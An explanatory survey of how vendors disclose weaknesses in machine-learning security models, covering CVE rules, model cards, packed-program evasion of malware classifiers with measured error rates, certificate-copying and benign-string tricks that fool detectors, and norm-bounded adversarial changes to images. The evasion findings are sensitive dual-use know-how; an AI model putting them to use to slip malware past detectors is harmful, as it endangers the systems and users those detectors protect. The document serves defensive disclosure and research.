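# How vendors disclose known weaknesses in machine learning models used for security

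## What a known weakness is and where it is disclosed

Many security products rely on machine learning models to detect malware in files, filter spam, recognise the face of a laptop's owner or search scanner readings for weapons. All of these models make mistakes, and their makers usually know some of the conditions that cause them. A known weakness is a condition in which the maker or the public knows the model fails, whether or not anyone has a fix. In two standard examples, malware detectors misjudge packed programs, which keep their code compressed or encrypted until they run, and image models give a different answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Some vendors publish such weaknesses alongside the model, while others tell only their customers or nobody.

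### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these models are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "malicious" and "harmless". Developers train a classifier on correctly labeled examples. It then gives each new input a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the product raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that the vendor or customer chooses. The classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

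Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. Its detector has a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 9,500 malicious files and misses 500. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless files, so slightly more than half of its 19,400 alarms are false. If the company raises the threshold until the false positive rate drops to 0.1%, only 990 false alarms remain, but the false negative rate might climb to 15%, which means 1,500 missed files. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are missed files and how many are false alarms. At the first setting, the detector classifies 98.96% of the files correctly, which is slightly worse than the 99% a program would get by never raising an alarm.

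Which error matters more depends on a person's role. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) note, for example, that the people who run a surveillance system want few misses, while the people under observation want few false alarms. The paper recommends that makers list all the error rates and explain which ones they put first.

### Inputs that somebody has altered

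Error rates come from a fixed set of test inputs, so they are a poor guide to how a model performs when an attacker chooses the inputs. A 5% miss rate is an average over the test files, and an attacker who knows which programs the model misses can send only those.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a model classified as speed limit signs, and people whose glasses caused a system in a high-security setting to misidentify them. It does not cover errors that nobody is trying to cause. Known weaknesses can lead to either kind of error, and some lead to both. For example, a detector may do badly on packed programs in routine testing, and an attacker may pack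 a program for that reason.

Any claim that a model withstands attack needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes full access, where the attacker has a copy of the model and can inspect its internals, from query access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Full access makes attacks easier, but query access is often enough.

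The limit on what an attacker can change is harder to justify. Researchers often allow only small changes to the input, measured by a norm such as L2, because this makes the problem mathematically tractable. Spring and colleagues object that an attacker who can write to a file can usually change as much of it as they like. The term "threat model" also causes confusion, because machine learning researchers use it for an assumption, while security staff use it for findings about what real attackers do. A buyer who reads "robust under our threat model" in the second sense will trust the model more than the test justifies.

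### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and incidents

The most familiar kind of software vulnerability is a mistake in a particular version of a product. The vendor ships a patch, which removes the flaw for customers who install it. Spring and colleagues call this a fix. They use "mitigation" only for measures that reduce the flaw's impact without removing it, such as filtering the traffic that reaches the product.

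Vendors can mitigate many weaknesses of machine learning models but not remove them, because the weakness may come from the training method itself. In 2020, Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network to its training examples. A vendor who retrains such a model will get the same kind of weakness again, and competitors who use the same procedure will get it too.

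A weakness differs from an incident, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A detector that misjudges packed programs has a weakness from the day it ships. An incident occurs only if a packed program gets past it and does damage, which may never happen or may happen without anyone tracing the cause.

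Experts disagree about whether a model's weakness also counts as a vulnerability. The answer matters in practice because security teams organise much of their work around CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for specific software vulnerabilities. According to Spring and colleagues, when US federal rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean those in a national database that includes only entries with a CVE identifier. Security teams can therefore overlook a weakness that doesn't have one.

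Under the CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organisations that assign CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the technology is machine learning, and they should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. But the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection" should normally not count as a vulnerability. The exceptions include techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and specific flaws in an implementation. This wording closely fits malware detectors, which are known to miss some malware, so a new way to evade one does not by default receive a CVE number.

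In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, security staff at the chipmaker NVIDIA go further. They argue that susceptibility to adversarial examples is a property of machine learning in general, so a CVE identifier for one model would only restate what is true of all models. They place the failure in the application that let an attacker query the model freely. They allow one possible exception, a model that someone has deliberately corrupted through its training data. NVIDIA describes CVE identifiers as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the CVE rules do not require a fix, which weakens that part of the argument. The point about generality is stronger, because an identifier is most useful when it identifies the product that readers need to act on. The AI working group of the CVE Board (2025), the body that oversees the catalogue, likewise reported that most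 problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models.

There is no settled rule for which model weaknesses receive a CVE identifier. MITRE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in a companion catalogue of flaw types, covers recognition systems that fail to handle adversarial inputs, and lists image recognition and automated cyber defence among the affected technologies. At least one product has received a CVE identifier for this type of flaw. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that lets someone at the machine impersonate its user. A plausible reason for treating login checks and malware detectors differently is that a login check has to enforce an explicit rule that nobody else gets in, while vendors promise only that a malware detector will catch a good share of malware.

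Such entries are rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found only one CVE entry about a machine learning model as of September 2022. It concerned the email security company Proofpoint, whose spam filter attackers could copy using its outputs and then learn to bypass. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used an AI system to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and classified roughly 670 of them (0.52%) as attacks on AI itself. The figure is approximate because the AI system may have misclassified some entries, but only a very large error would mean that such entries are common.

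### The channels of disclosure

A weakness can reach the public, or part of it, through several kinds of document.

| Channel | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developers | Engineers, buyers, policymakers, people the model affects | Intended uses, test results, limits |
| Vendor data sheet | The vendor's product and marketing staff | Prospective buyers | Features and selected performance figures |
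| Advisory | The vendor, or a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in Pittsburgh | Security staff who run the product | The flaw, the products affected, what to do |
| Catalogue number | An organisation with authority from the CVE Program, often the vendor itself | Security staff, who also feed it to scanning tools | A name for the flaw, the product, the type of flaw |
| Research paper | Academics and security researchers | Other researchers, vendors, attackers | An attack or a test, with success rates under a stated threat model |
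| Confidential document | The vendor or a tester it has hired | Customers under a non-disclosure agreement, regulators | Results and failure conditions that the vendor keeps from the public |

The vendor is involved in most of these disclosures. Even for a CVE number, the CVE Program first offers the assignment to the organisation whose remit fits best, often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides. Vendors that assign their own numbers must also publish the accompanying information where anyone can read it without logging in.

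Research papers are the main way weaknesses are disclosed outside the vendor's control. Security researchers commonly practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and give it time to prepare a fix. But Spring and colleagues observed that researchers who attack machine learning models tend to publish without warning anyone. Waiting is less useful when no fix is in prospect, although a vendor could still use the time to put mitigations in place.

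Reports from outsiders do not always become public. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know some of these systems existed. Organisations may also prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems when no norms oblige them to deal with what they find, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*.

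The disclosure channels are also poorly linked. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for tracking the components of AI systems, notes that model cards carry no CVE information, so they do not lead readers to the relevant advisory. A separate catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, assigns its own numbers to AI flaws, but *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted just 40 public entries, all from 2022 and 2023. The lack of a CVE number is also weak evidence that no flaw exists. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies in August 2026 that the CVE catalogue is not comprehensive and that they should also repair flaws that do not qualify for it.

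### The original model card

The model card is the only channel in the table designed specifically for machine learning. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in 2018 as a one- or two-page record to accompany a released model. They had seen face recognition and other commercial systems fail for particular groups of people, and these failures were discovered only after the systems were in use. They recommended reporting test results separately for each group and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a high error rate for, say, older men.

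The proposal has nine sections:

1. Model details, including the version, the licence and a contact address
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
3. Factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
4. Metrics, including the decision threshold and the reason for choosing it
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses
8. Ethical considerations
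9. Caveats and recommendations

The model card format has no section for security information, such as a threat model or results against an attacker who alters the inputs, though later writers have proposed adding one. A developer could still disclose a weakness to such attacks, most naturally under factors or caveats. The format does work for the kinds of weakness it was designed to disclose. One of the two original sample cards, for a model that scores comments for toxicity, shows that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that a later version did better.

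Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits and adversarial testing as complements.

### Restrictions on use

Makers who cannot remove a weakness often restrict how the model may be used. The mildest restriction is an out-of-scope statement. Mitchell and colleagues give the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. Such a statement warns careful customers but does not prevent the use it rules out. It may later help the maker argue that the customer was responsible for a failure.

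Licence terms turn such a statement into an obligation for the customer who accepts them. This helps prevent careless deployment but does little to stop an attacker.

The maker can also limit attackers' access by keeping the model on its own servers, restricting who may query it and how often, or returning only a verdict instead of a detailed score. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), the remedy in the Proofpoint case was to limit the information that the service gave out. Makers can't restrict access this way once they have published the model itself.

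Finally, deployment advice tells the customer how to work around the weakness. MITRE's suggestions for adversarial inputs include running several models side by side and passing doubtful cases to a person or fallback software. The sample card for the toxicity model gives a simpler form of advice, stating that the model is not meant for fully automated moderation. Such advice can help a great deal, but only if the customer reads it and has the staff or money to follow it.

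The effect of publishing a weakness therefore depends on who learns what from it and what each of them can do next. A security team that learns of a weakness without a patch can add a second protection, accept the risk or stop using the product. It can do none of these if the vendor has not revealed which model the product contains, and Spring and colleagues note that vendors of proprietary products rarely do. An attacker with query access can try the technique and see whether it works. A regulator may be able to demand the test results, while a person whom the model wrongly flags may never hear that it exists.

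## Packed programs and malware classifiers

Packing is one of the oldest known weaknesses of malware classifiers, and researchers have measured it often enough that a vendor could describe it precisely. In experiments, classifiers perform fairly well on common packers that appeared in their training files but can fail badly on others, and many of the failures are false alarms on harmless software. These results support a narrower claim than the common summary that "packing defeats machine learning".

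### What a packer does to a file

A Windows program file starts with a header that tells the operating system how to load it. The sections after the header hold machine code, data and resources such as icons, along with a table of the Windows functions that the program imports. A static classifier converts the contents of the file into features without running the program. Features are numbers that represent properties such as the file's size or whether it contains a particular string of text.

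Packing works in four steps:

1. The packer compresses or encrypts the original sections.
2. It stores the result as data in a new file with a new header.
3. It adds a short unpacking routine and makes this the first code to run.
4. When somebody starts the program, the routine restores the original code in memory and jumps to it.

When a packed program runs, it restores its original code and then behaves as it did before packing. UPX, a popular free packer, does little more than this. Commercial protectors such as Themida add encryption and defences against debugging tools. The most elaborate packers restore only a fragment of the code at a time, so the complete original is never in memory (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, NDSS 2020).

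According to *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025), static analysis of a packed program reveals only the unpacking routine and the compressed or encrypted data. That describes the code fairly well, but a classifier can also read the file's header and measure how random the data looks (its entropy). Many packers also leave parts of the original program in place. UPX keeps one imported function from each library the program uses, and several packers keep the Rich header, a record of the build tools that Microsoft's linker writes into a file.

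### Why legitimate software uses packers

Software companies pack programs to make downloads smaller, deter copying and protect their code from competitors, and game developers do it to make cheating harder. In three years of files from one security vendor's customers, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of malicious programs and in up to 50% of harmless ones. *ViPER* (Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports shares of 76.20% and 73.08% in a collection of 200,000 Windows programs, although installers were counted as packed. Packing alone is therefore weak evidence that a Windows program is malicious.

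The findings differ for macOS. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) identified packers in only 1.36% of its macOS malware, and UPX, the only common packer it detected, did not appear in any of its harmless files. Vendors therefore have to name the platform when they disclose a weakness related to packing.

### Two datasets with known packers

Aghakhani and colleagues needed programs that they knew to be either malicious or harmless, and either packed or unpacked. Their "wild" dataset holds 50,724 Windows programs that a security vendor or the makers of EMBER, a public research collection, had gathered from real use. It contains 4,396 unpacked harmless files, 12,647 packed harmless files and 33,681 packed malicious files, but no unpacked malicious files. The researchers had found 5,752 malicious files that looked unpacked, but they discarded them all after inspecting 20 by hand and finding that 18 contained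 unpacking code their tools had missed.

For the "lab" dataset, the researchers ran all 50,724 programs through nine available packers, including UPX and Themida, and a tenth they wrote themselves. Some packers failed on some programs, which left 341,444 packed files. The researchers extracted 56,543 features from each file. They tried several kinds of model, got similar results, and report mainly on a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees to classify each file.

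### Learning the packer instead of the malware

In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on unpacked harmless files and packed malicious files. It then wrongly flagged 2.64% of new unpacked harmless programs, but 23.40% of packed harmless ones. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) had warned that a model can easily learn to treat packing as a sign of malware, because most packed files in training collections are malicious.

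In a harsher test, the researchers divided the nine packers into four "good" ones, used only on harmless training files, and five "bad" ones, used only on malicious training files. They then swapped the roles for the test files. Across all the ways of dividing the packers, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had learned to recognise packers and almost nothing else. Packers are easy to learn to recognise; a separate model told the nine apart with 99.99% precision.

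Commercial products showed signs of the same bias. Aghakhani and colleagues used Themida to pack 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, then submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. More than ten engines flagged 564 of these harmless files. Six of the engines were machine learning products that their makers described as using only static analysis, and at least five of those six flagged 553 of the files.

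In February 2019 the researchers sent the same six engines 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files for each packer. False positive rates ran from 67% to 92%. One engine flagged about 78% of both the harmless and the malicious files packed with UPX, so its verdict did not indicate whether a UPX-packed file was malicious. These rates may not match what a customer sees, because an installed product can combine a static engine with other protections, and VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products. The tendency to flag harmless packed files is hard to dispute, though, and earlier work had also found it. In 2013 Lakshman Nataraj packed 16,663 harmless Windows files, and for three of the four packers, at least ten engines flagged 96.7% of the packed files.

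The bias can also spread to new classifiers, because researchers who lack reliable labels often take them from VirusTotal. If the antivirus engines there flag a harmless packed program, it becomes a "malicious" training example.

### The signal that survives packing

Aghakhani and colleagues expected a classifier to do poorly once packing no longer separated harmless from malicious files. They added packed harmless programs to the training files in growing proportions, spread evenly over the nine packers. The false positive rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. When they trained and tested on one packer at a time, the classifier wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of harmless files and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malware. Those error rates would annoy a product's users, but the classifier can clearly tell most packed malware from packed harmless programs.

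Static analysis can work on packed programs because packers preserve some useful information. A classifier using only the Rich header was 89.03% accurate on files packed with Themida, and another using only the imported functions was 89.11% accurate on files packed with UPX. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) also criticises treating packing as a "catch all" that thwarts static analysis, but adds that the packers must not be too novel.

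Much of this information has little to do with what the program does. One influential feature was the amount of initialised data listed in the file header. Malicious programs tended to have higher values than harmless ones among files packed with Themida, but lower values among files packed with MPRESS. Such a pattern may not hold in another collection of files.

The carefully trained classifier is also easy to manipulate. Aghakhani and colleagues took 2,494 malicious files that it had caught and added text and byte sequences common in harmless programs, without changing what the files do. The classifier then labeled 2,483 of them as harmless. They also report about 50% evasion with 150 malicious files in a public competition, and other researchers used a similar method against Cylance's commercial engine. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) treats this as a separate problem from packing, because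 a small change aimed at a particular model can work without hiding the program.

### Unfamiliar packers and full encryption

Attackers often write their own packers, so a classifier's performance on unfamiliar packers matters most. Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer out of training at a time and tested the classifier on files from that packer. For six of the nine packers, it wrongly flagged between 5% and 17% of harmless programs as malware. For the other three, the rate was much higher, at 43.65% with tElock, 47.49% with PECompact and 83.06% with kkrunchy. The classifier still caught at least 95% of the malware in every case, so unfamiliar packers mainly reduced its accuracy on harmless programs.

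The researchers identified part of the cause. The classifier relied heavily on the headers of compressed archives inside program resources, which were far more common in harmless files. Few of the programs that tElock and PECompact managed to pack contained such archives. Kkrunchy removes version information that the other packers usually keep.

Missed malware became the larger problem in a more realistic test. A classifier trained on the lab dataset missed about 42% of the packed malware in the wild dataset (the paper gives both 41.98% and 41.84%) and wrongly flagged 7.27% of the packed harmless files. Training on files from well-known packers was not enough for the classifier to reliably detect malware packed by real attackers.

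The tenth packer, which the team wrote, encrypts the entire program. A classifier trained and tested on its output still reached 72.67% accuracy, but only because harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected file size and entropy. When those two features were removed and the others were selected again, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. For this packer, the claim that "packing defeats machine learning" is true, at least for static analysis. A classifier can flag every file from such a packer or pass every one, so if legitimate companies use it too, the classifier will either flag their programs or miss the malware.

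### Later studies

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023), a large study, appears to contradict these results. The researchers collected 67,000 malicious files, 100 from each of 670 malware families, and 16,611 harmless ones. The correlation between the share of packed files in a family and a static classifier's performance on that family was 0.015, indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that off-the-shelf packers hinder a human analyst far more than they hinder a classifier. For packed files, however, the classifier relied much less on sequences of machine instructions and more on raw byte sequences.

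Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, tested five detectors against eight packers and obfuscation tools. Three detectors treated the file as a greyscale image, and these performed much worse on packed files. LightGBM, a decision-tree model, was the most robust. It uses extracted features much as the 2020 classifier did. The table gives its error rates on files from each tool, first when the training data included files from that tool and then when it included files from the other seven instead.

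| Tool | Harmless files flagged, tool in training | Malware missed, tool in training | Harmless files flagged, tool left out | Malware missed, tool left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPX | 1.1% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Themida | 1.1% | 0.6% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Enigma | 1.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| MPress | 1.3% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Hyperion | 0.4% | 98.8% | 75.9% | 1.0% |
| Amber | 3.4% | 10.1% | 49.1% | 1.4% |
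| Nimcrypt2 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 27.8% | 53.9% |
| Mangle | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 77.2% |

The detector can handle the first four tools even when they are unfamiliar. Hyperion encrypts the whole program, as the tenth packer of 2020 did, and training on Hyperion's output only replaced false alarms with missed malware. Mangle, which is not a packer, replaces telltale strings and copies a code-signing certificate, which a developer uses to vouch for a file, from a legitimate program. When Gibert and colleagues copied the certificate and changed nothing else, a version of the detector trained on unpacked files caught only 31% of the malware.

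The researchers also submitted packed files to eight commercial engines on VirusTotal. Of the six that could process the harmless files packed with UPX, five wrongly flagged between 2% and 11% of them, and one flagged 49%. All eight engines flagged more than three quarters of the harmless files packed with Enigma, which developers use to protect commercial software. Two engines passed all the malware packed with Nimcrypt2. The UPX figures look better than those from 2019, but the engines are anonymous and the files differ, so the comparison is weak evidence that vendors have fixed anything.

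Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, went back to the wild dataset to learn what classifiers rely on. They trained a neural network on six mixtures of packed and unpacked files, approximated each trained model with a readable decision tree, and examined the most important features by hand. Between 85% and 90% of these features reflected packing, certificates, text fragments or other by-products of how the file was built. When the harmless files were unpacked and the malware was packed, the top feature was usually a four-letter string that a common compiler leaves in ordinary code. Once the mixture included packed harmless files, traces of certificates ranked highest, even when every file was packed.

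The models in that study were at least 90% accurate, so a model can score well on a test while relying entirely on such by-products. The method is limited because a decision tree only approximates the network and because deciding which features reflect behaviour takes judgement. But the certificate experiment by Gibert and colleagues supports the finding directly, because changing only the certificate changed the verdict.

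### Why the results differ

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different errors. Dambra and colleagues measured whether packing made malware harder to detect. A classifier that flagged every packed program would do very well on that measure, even though it would raise false alarms on harmless software, which were the most striking failures of 2020. Their correlation is also weak evidence about unfamiliar packers, because they drew training and test files from the same families. UPX accounted for 14 of the 22 percentage points of packed malware in their collection, and it is among the easiest packers to handle.

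The studies also disagree about which files are packed. Dambra and colleagues relied on tools that look for traces of known packers, and they warn that 22% is a lower bound. The true share is probably well above that. *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (Zhong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked such tools on about 160,000 Windows programs by testing which unpacker could open each file. On average, tools that look for general signs of packing recognised 63.6% of the packed files. Detect It Easy, which the Dambra, Gibert and Qaiser studies all used, named the right packer 48% of the time. If many files labelled unpacked are really packed, comparing the two groups will understate the effect of packing. When Zhong and colleagues corrected the labels and unpacked the files first, the average precision of sorting malware into categories rose by 13.6 percentage points.

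The evidence suggests that common packers only slightly reduce a well-trained classifier's detection rate, though they may still cause many false alarms. Custom packers and full encryption are a serious problem that more training data does not reliably solve.

### What a useful disclosure would say

A vendor can turn this evidence into a page that customers can act on. Gibert and colleagues trained one version of the LightGBM detector on equal numbers of packed and unpacked files from a public collection, which is close to what a careful vendor might do. If that detector were a product, the packing section of its model card could read as follows, with the rates they measured:

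> This model classifies Windows programs from their contents, without unpacking or running them. Half of its training files were packed, most often with UPX. It flags 0.4% of harmless unpacked programs and misses 0.5% of unpacked malware. For files packed with UPX, it flags 11.7% of harmless programs and misses 3.8% of malware. The rates are 6.1% and 2.2% for MPress, 11.7% and 1.3% for Themida, and 14.7% and 9.4% for Enigma. Alarms are unreliable for files packed with Hyperion, Amber or Nimcrypt2, because the model flags 98%, 56% and 69% of harmless programs packed with them, respectively. It also misses 90% of malware altered with Mangle, which copies a legitimate program's certificate. Results are unpredictable for packers not listed here. When we left one packer out of training and tested on it, the model flagged between 4% and 76% of harmless programs and missed between 1% and 54% of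 malware. We recommend sending packed files to an unpacking tool or a sandbox before acting on the verdict, rather than deleting them automatically, and verifying that each signature is valid for the file that carries it.

A vaguer disclosure, such as "may be less accurate on obfuscated files", is true of every static classifier, so it does not help a buyer choose between two products. It also suggests that the danger is missed malware, although ordinary packers more often cause false alarms. A company that scans 10,000 harmless programs would get about 40 false alarms from this detector if the programs were unpacked and about 1,170 if they were packed with UPX. A customer who knows this can, for example, test its own packed software before switching on automatic deletion.

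The advice at the end of the card also needs caveats. A sandbox, which runs the program in isolation and records what it does, is slow, and malware may detect it and hide its malicious behaviour. Dambra and colleagues ran each file for up to five minutes, and the classifier they trained only on recorded behaviour caught 89% of malware, compared with 96% for the static one. Malware can also carry a valid signature, as Aghakhani and colleagues note Stuxnet and Flame did. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) describes a system in which one model detects packing, a general unpacker restores the program and a second model classifies the result. This helps only when the unpacker succeeds, and elaborate packers are designed to prevent that.

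A vendor could at least have the product mark packed files, so that customers know when to distrust a verdict. Recognising packing is easier than recognising malice, and *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) found that models can often recognise it even for packers they have never seen. Detecting packing does not make the verdict itself much better. When Qaiser and colleagues built a packing detector into an image-based malware classifier, the detector recognised packed files almost perfectly, but the classifier's score for detecting malware rose only from 0.924 to 0.926, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

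Vendors could produce the figures for such a page without much difficulty. Aghakhani and colleagues published their code and all 392,168 files, and *EMBER2024* (2025) provides data on 3.2 million more, many of them labeled by packer. Even so, researchers usually report a single headline rate. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the EMBER2024 classifier has a 94.48% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and notes that performance drops substantially on a special set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine on VirusTotal had initially missed.

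A vendor that wants reliable rates for each packer should pack the test files itself, because tools that identify packers make many mistakes. It would also have to date the results and repeat the tests as new packers appear. Naming the packers that the classifier handles poorly might help an attacker choose one, but Gibert and colleagues point out that trying another packer is already an obvious step and takes far less skill than designing an attack on the model.

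## Small changes to images and the L2 norm

A vendor can list the packers that its malware detector handles badly, but no one can make such a list for an image classifier, because an attacker can alter a picture in countless ways, many too slight for a person to notice. Researchers instead limit the size of the change and measure how often the model still gives the right answer. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of image classifiers that resist such attacks, includes an ordinary classifier for comparison, which labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% of the altered ones.

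Robustness figures depend on how the tester measures the size of a change to an image. A model can do well under one measure and fail almost completely under another, so a vendor can publish a true and impressive number that misleads customers.

### How to measure a change

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale these values from 0 to 1. Most image files allow 256 levels per value, so the smallest step is 1/255. Each image in CIFAR-10, a public collection of pictures in ten categories, is 32 by 32 pixels and so has 3,072 values.

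A change to such an image is a list of 3,072 amounts, one to add to each value. A norm turns the list into a single size:

- The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared amounts.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single value changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of all the amounts, ignoring their signs.

The attacker starts with an image x that the model labels correctly and looks for a change δ that makes the model give x + δ a different label. The norm of δ must not exceed a chosen radius, usually written ε, and every value in the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. The model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly after the attack, and its clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images.

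Most tests assume that the attacker has full access to the model. The attacker can then calculate how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the model's error, change the image in the direction that increases the error, reduce the total change to the permitted size if it is too large, and repeat. Random noise of the same size is usually far less harmful because it isn't chosen to increase the error.

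### One image under three limits

The table applies three limits that researchers often use for CIFAR-10 to an image with 3,072 values.

| Limit | Most that one value can change | Most that every value can change at once |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 8/255 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2.3/255 |
| L1, 12 | 1, the full range | about 1/255 |

If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is about 3.5 times the L2 limit of 0.5. Under the L2 limit, an attacker could change only about 254 of the 3,072 values by that much, but could instead change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the L-infinity limit permits. Neither limit is therefore stricter in every case. The L-infinity limit suits faint changes across the whole picture, the L1 limit suits large changes to a few points, and the L2 limit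 falls between them.

The radius is also hard to interpret without the size of the image. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, models commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, an L2 radius of 1 allows changing one value by 255, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8.

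### Resistance to one kind of change

Developers usually harden an image classifier through adversarial training, which means attacking the model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses an artificial example to show why the choice of attacks can matter so much.

In their example, a model must guess whether a label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and many weak clues, which lean slightly towards the label but contain a lot of random noise. With 10,000 weak clues that lean by 0.02 each, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is immune to tiny changes spread over all the inputs, but an attacker can defeat it by changing that clue. A model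 that adds up the weak clues is barely affected by changes to a few of them, but moving every weak clue by 0.04 against the label reverses the direction in which they lean.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this setting no model can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks. They cautioned that real images are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't establish that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. But it shows how a model can become resistant to one attack by relying on the information that another attack can change.

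In their experiments, the conflict was milder. They trained a CIFAR-10 model against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and it labelled 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker could choose between an L-infinity and an L1 change for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%. Training against both attacks raised it to 61.1%, still below the 66.2% that would have been possible if resisting one attack had not weakened resistance to the other.

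*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tests CIFAR-10 models with the three limits in the table above. The next table gives the models' robust accuracy. The last column counts an image only if the model withstands all three attacks on it. The L1 row comes from a smaller network, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

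| Changes used in training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| L1 (smaller network) | 22.0% | 64.8% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| L-infinity, then briefly L-infinity and L1 | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |

In these results, robustness under one norm sometimes carries over to another, despite the common claim that the two are unrelated. The model trained against L-infinity changes resists L2 changes considerably, though 15 percentage points less than the model trained against L2 changes. It has almost no resistance to L1 changes. On ImageNet the transfer to L2 was less reliable. One network trained against L-infinity changes scored 29.8% on that norm, 17.7% at an L2 radius of 2 and 0.0% under L1, while a network of a different design scored 41.7%, 45.3% and 2.7%. If a vendor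 reports robustness under only one norm, a customer therefore can't work out the figures for the others.

The last row of the table is encouraging for vendors. Croce and Hein took the finished L-infinity model and trained it for only three more passes through the data, alternating between L-infinity and L1 attacks but never using L2 attacks. Its accuracy against all three attacks rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its accuracy against L-infinity attacks alone fell by about 11 points. For a simple linear classifier, they showed that resistance to L1 and L-infinity changes guarantees resistance to L2 changes of up to about 0.62, and their results suggest that something similar holds for larger networks.

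### Current results

RobustBench keeps a separate table for each norm. The best CIFAR-10 model in its L-infinity table has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The best model in the L2 table has a clean accuracy of 95.54% and a robust accuracy of 84.97% at a radius of 0.5. The L2 score is higher partly because the limit is milder, so it isn't evidence that L2 attacks are closer to being solved.

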